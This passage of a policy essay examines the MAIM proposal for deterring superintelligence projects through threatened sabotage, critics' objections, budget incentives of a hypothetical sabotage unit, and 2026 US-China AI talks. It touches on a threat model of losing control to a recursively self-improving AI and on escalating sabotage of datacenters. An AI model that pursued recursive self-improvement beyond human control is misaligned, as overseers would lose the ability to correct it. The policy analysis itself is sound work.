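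Their support also carried little risk, since Trump was very unlikely to agree. The companies kept building AI, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia increased their combined spending on lobbyists that quarter. An executive who wants everyone to slow down may have good reason to continue while competitors do, so his conduct before an agreement does not show whether he is sincere.

In early October Trump announced a voluntary safety accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies. He rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), even though his summit with Xi Jinping had made some progress. His answer resembled what OpenAI had told Washington for years, that China was close behind and the United States had to move faster. Snyder found the same problem in imperial coalitions, whose leaders could not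 drop an argument once others had come to believe it.

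## Proposals to sabotage rival AI projects

In September 2026 Trump refused a slowdown, the kind of response that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had expected. Two of the three had business interests in military AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, called a voluntary halt implausible because armed forces want exactly the dangerous abilities that would trigger one, and because each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. It argued that states would instead hold each other back by threatening sabotage, a standoff it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other could still destroy it.

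### How the standoff would work

If only one state had superintelligence, it could invent weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might find a way around its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals would therefore be threatened whether the project succeeded or failed, so they would try to disable the project before either happened. A government that expects this sabotage has less reason to start such a project.

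In this account, the most dangerous step is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds a better one. A country with a lead of a few months might then get too far ahead for others to catch up.

Hendrycks and his co-authors say that states are already close to this position because large AI projects are hard to protect. They describe a ladder of responses that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on datacenters to wider hostilities. They think that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and that each side should know the other's ladder so that it does not mistake a limited attack for the start of a war.

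Hendrycks and his co-authors also set conditions for the standoff. They want understandings that nobody will fortify datacenters against attack, similar to the limits the United States and the Soviet Union placed on missile defenses in 1972. They want datacenters located far from cities, and advanced chips kept away from terrorists and small hostile states. They also want rivals to accept inspections, so that nobody attacks a datacenter that only runs chatbots.

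Hendrycks and his co-authors do not want the standoff to last for decades. They expect governments to accept verification because it would lower the risk of sabotage, and they list four ways to make the arrangement more stable:

| | Acting alone | Acting with the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the rival is doing | Espionage | Verification |
| Stopping a dangerous project | Sabotage | Joint off-switches |

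If governments moved entirely from the left column to the right, an agency that spies and sabotages would lose much of its work. But Hendrycks and colleagues also write that states will break treaties unless someone threatens force. That suggests an agreement in which inspectors visit datacenters while saboteurs stay ready to enforce the rules. The agency would have much less reason to oppose this kind of agreement, though the rival would have more reason to oppose it.

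### Objections and replies

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025) answered several critics. Some doubted that a state could tell how far a rival had got. Jason Ross Arnold warned that poor visibility and sudden advances could catch governments off guard. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues feared that bad intelligence would lead a state to attack too early. David Abecassis argued that recursive self-improvement by AI might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond.

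Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections have an intelligence recursion, in which AI develops better AI, taking months to years, and that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). That is true, but a government with a sabotage unit ready has more ways to act on a bad estimate. Satellite photographs eventually corrected American estimates of Soviet missiles, but a satellite photograph of a datacenter does not show what the computers inside are doing.

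Other critics doubted that the threat would deter anyone. Rehman and his colleagues pointed out that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. A short calculation shows when they are right. Let V be the value of success, p the chance that rivals stop the project, and c the extra cost of having rivals stop it compared with giving it up voluntarily. That extra cost includes wasted construction and the risk of a wider conflict. Going ahead is worthwhile as long as

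(1 − p) × V > p × c

so the threat deters only if c is larger than V × (1 − p)/p.

| Chance that rivals stop the project | Extra cost needed to deter it, as a share of V |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 99% | 1% |

If the extra loss from being sabotaged is zero, the threat works only if sabotage is certain. The calculation also leaves out the danger that the rival will win if the state stops, which makes stopping even less attractive. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM would be useful even against a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM would delay a rival, but a weaker argument that it would deter one.

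A sabotage unit could also always use the table to argue for more money, because a 50 percent chance of success hardly deters anyone and an improvement from 90 to 99 percent would still look useful.

Rehman's group also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja said this mistook self-defense for aggression, since a state that seeks total dominance is itself coercing others. They thought a known series of escalating responses would reduce misunderstandings. They did not think governments needed to say exactly what would provoke an attack, because American threats to answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons seem to work without a precise limit. But if the limit is vague, someone has to judge when the rival has crossed it, and the agency with access to the rival's networks would supply much of the evidence.

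### Who would get the mission

Hendrycks and Khoja expect existing agencies to prepare for sabotage and do not propose a new one. When critics suggested that governments might lack the foresight to prepare, the two replied that intelligence officers need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI, and that "cyber command" needs little excuse to develop attacks on datacenters, because such preparation is already its job. They meant this as evidence that the threat of sabotage is credible, but it also implies that agencies could take on the mission before any political leader had decided that the danger justified it.

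In the United States, the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would be the most likely agencies to sabotage a rival AI project, and the armed services would carry out any physical attack. It is harder to say who would do this in China. The Ministry of State Security and the army both have experienced hackers, but stopping an AI project in peacetime is a different assignment from preparing for wartime sabotage, as the Volt Typhoon hackers apparently did.

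Hendrycks and Khoja name no agency that already has orders to sabotage AI projects. Such orders would almost certainly be secret, so public documents can't reliably show whether they exist.

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate US AI policy. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI of every kind. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, leads the task force, which answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is one of three vice chairs. The other two run the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott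 Bessent are members, and David Sacks advises from outside.

Under its charter, the Force is to plan responses to AI-enabled threats "to our society" while preventing overregulation. The wording Riley quotes does not mention sabotage. Clayton has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, until about the start of February 2027. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, describes the new job as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. On this evidence, the Force is a policy-setting committee and would not carry out attacks itself.

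Clayton's two jobs are still an awkward combination, because he must tell the president how far China has got as director of national intelligence and keep America ahead as head of the Force. He has said that "the risk of not being first is high" and that a slowdown would be a bad strategy. But *Trump intel pick to play ‘helpful’ role in agreeing economic strategy* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in July he said the two countries could still work together economically.

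### Why a sabotage unit might resist an agreement

Suppose the United States created a unit to sabotage Chinese AI projects, and the two governments later negotiated limits on AI. An agreement that ended sabotage would cut the unit's budget and end its access to Chinese networks. If the agreement collapsed, the unit might need a long time to regain that access. A commander who did not care about her budget could therefore still object to a temporary halt, and outsiders could hardly tell whether she was just defending her job.

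Few people could question her, because even legislators with clearances would hear about the Chinese program largely from the unit. If she reported that China was preparing to cheat, she could say that her sources were too sensitive to share. The unit's results would be as hard to check as the effect of Stuxnet, so if a Chinese model came out late, the unit could claim to have delayed it.

The unit probably would not oppose an agreement openly. It could use a better argument from Hendrycks and his co-authors, that no treaty will hold without the threat of force. The commander could endorse the agreement and ask only to keep her access to Chinese networks in case China broke it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff attached safeguards to the agreements of 1963 and 1972 in much the same way, and both agreements passed. Those safeguards required nothing of Moscow, but under this one China would have to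 admit inspectors to its datacenters while American saboteurs stayed inside its networks. China would very likely refuse, and the commander could still truthfully say she had supported the agreement.

### Why it might go along

If the NSA, Cyber Command or the CIA got the mission, sabotaging AI projects would be a small part of its work. Its director could give up the mission and still have hackers to watch and governments to spy on.

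Much of the work would also continue under an agreement, because a unit has to know what a rival is building whether it intends to sabotage the project or to check that the rival has stopped it. Agreements can even make it easier to find out. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials said in July 2026 that talks on AI safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. An intelligence agency might welcome that insight, but Chinese officials might object to talks expected to expose their country's vulnerabilities.

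Political leaders can also overrule an agency, as Ben-Gurion overruled the head of the Mossad in 1963. But Ben-Gurion had other advisers who thought the rockets were less dangerous. A president who hears about Chinese AI from only one unit would find it much harder to know when the unit was wrong.

### A unit with $2 billion

How strongly these motives pull depends partly on what share of the unit's work is sabotage. Suppose that a unit spends $1.2 billion a year on sabotage and $0.8 billion on monitoring. (The figures are invented.) If an agreement ends the sabotage, the unit keeps its $2 billion only if spending on monitoring grows to

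2.0 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5 times

its old level. More generally, if sabotage takes up a share s of the budget, monitoring has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s).

| Share of the budget spent on sabotage | Growth in monitoring needed to lose nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 30% | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

The agreement would barely affect a unit that spends a tenth of its budget on sabotage, but a unit that does almost nothing else would need a completely new mission.

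The commander may also doubt that the money will last. Suppose she sees a three in four chance that legislators will keep paying for the larger monitoring program, and a one in four chance that they will soon cut it back to $0.8 billion. To expect $2 billion on average, she needs a monitoring budget of M, where

0.75 × M + 0.25 × 0.8 = 2.0

and M is $2.4 billion, or three times the old level. A government could therefore save money by making its promise more believable, for example with a commitment that runs for several years.

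The commander's superiors would see the same agreement differently. If spending on monitoring only doubles, to $1.6 billion, the unit loses $0.4 billion, a fifth of its budget. If the unit belongs to an agency that spends $20 billion a year, the agency loses 2 percent of its budget. The agency's director might accept that loss without complaint, even if the commander fought the agreement.

Growth of this size is possible, since the On-Site Inspection Agency grew much faster in its first years. But that agency had no sabotage mission to protect when it started, and nobody knows how many inspectors an AI agreement would need. Even a full budget would not satisfy everyone in the unit. People who are good at breaking into networks may not want to audit datacenters, and the officers who led the sabotage work would probably lose influence to those who led the monitoring.

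### The US–China talks of 2026

In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start new talks on AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a leading part for the United States. His counterpart was apparently Vice Premier He Lifeng, though the source for this is a blog post, *Bessent says a U.S.-China AI dialogue framework is now on paper* (Mark, 2026).

Late on September 25, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. Bessent had focused on the channel in meetings the previous weekend. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent later said he expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models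 before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He said at one point that the understanding covered "any military decisions" and at another spoke of "major" military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which reprints a Reuters story. An understanding limited to major actions would leave the Pentagon free to use small drones that pick their own targets. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

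The Treasury was a convenient choice to lead these talks because it has no hackers or autonomous weapons to protect. Trump showed the clearest reluctance, saying in September that he did not want new safeguards to endanger the American lead. AsiaOne names no agency that objected to the November understanding. It reports a disagreement between Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, but over selling chips to China. The Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on those chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so the talks did not stop that work either.

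No agency appears to have lost money, staff or a mission. The two governments agreed to talk, warn each other and keep people in charge of major attacks, but not to allow inspections, limit AI training or stay out of each other's datacenters. An agency determined to protect a sabotage mission would have had little reason to object, so the apparent lack of opposition is only weak evidence that such an agency would accept a real limit.

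The talks could still help with one of the dangers Rehman and his colleagues described, because a government that suspected sabotage could use the incident channel to ask about it before retaliating. But the other government would have strong reasons to deny a covert attack, and its answer would be hard to check.

### How a government could keep the mission under control

A government that wants a sabotage unit can make the unit easier to close later. The most useful precaution is probably to have people who gain nothing from sabotage estimate the rival's progress. They would need the raw evidence as well as the unit's summaries. The unit would certainly object that sharing the evidence increases the risk of leaks, which is true.

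Separating analysts from organizations with a stake in a threat removes a motive for exaggeration, but the analysts can still be wrong because they know too little. During the missile gap, even the State Department greatly overestimated the Soviet force. The separation also has to extend to the top of the government. If independent analysts report to an official who has promised to keep America first in AI, he may still pass on the more alarming estimate.

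An expiry date would also help. A president could approve the mission for two years and require the unit to withdraw from the rival's networks unless he renewed the order in writing, after hearing from diplomats and independent analysts. Supporters of the mission would have to make their case again, and negotiators could offer to let it lapse without first persuading anyone to abolish an agency. Renewal might become a formality, however, and the unit would probably issue more alarming warnings before each deadline, though independent analysts could at least check whether new evidence accompanied them. Even if the order lapsed, the rival could not confirm that the saboteurs had left.

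The third precaution, a promise of verification work, directly addresses the unit's budget. The promise would help most if the government made it before negotiations began, while the unit was still deciding whether to support them. But the rival may not want former saboteurs as inspectors, particularly since American intelligence used UN inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping. The government could reassure the rival by putting the monitoring staff in a separate inspectorate that excluded the saboteurs, but this would offer nothing to the saboteurs, who have the strongest reason to resist negotiations.

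Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually carry out inspections. A system could examine a datacenter's work on site and report only whether it broke the rules, which would reveal far less than a visit by foreign experts. If this worked, both governments would find inspections easier to accept. But AI inspections would need far fewer people, so a government would have less inspection work to offer the unit whose mission it wanted to end.
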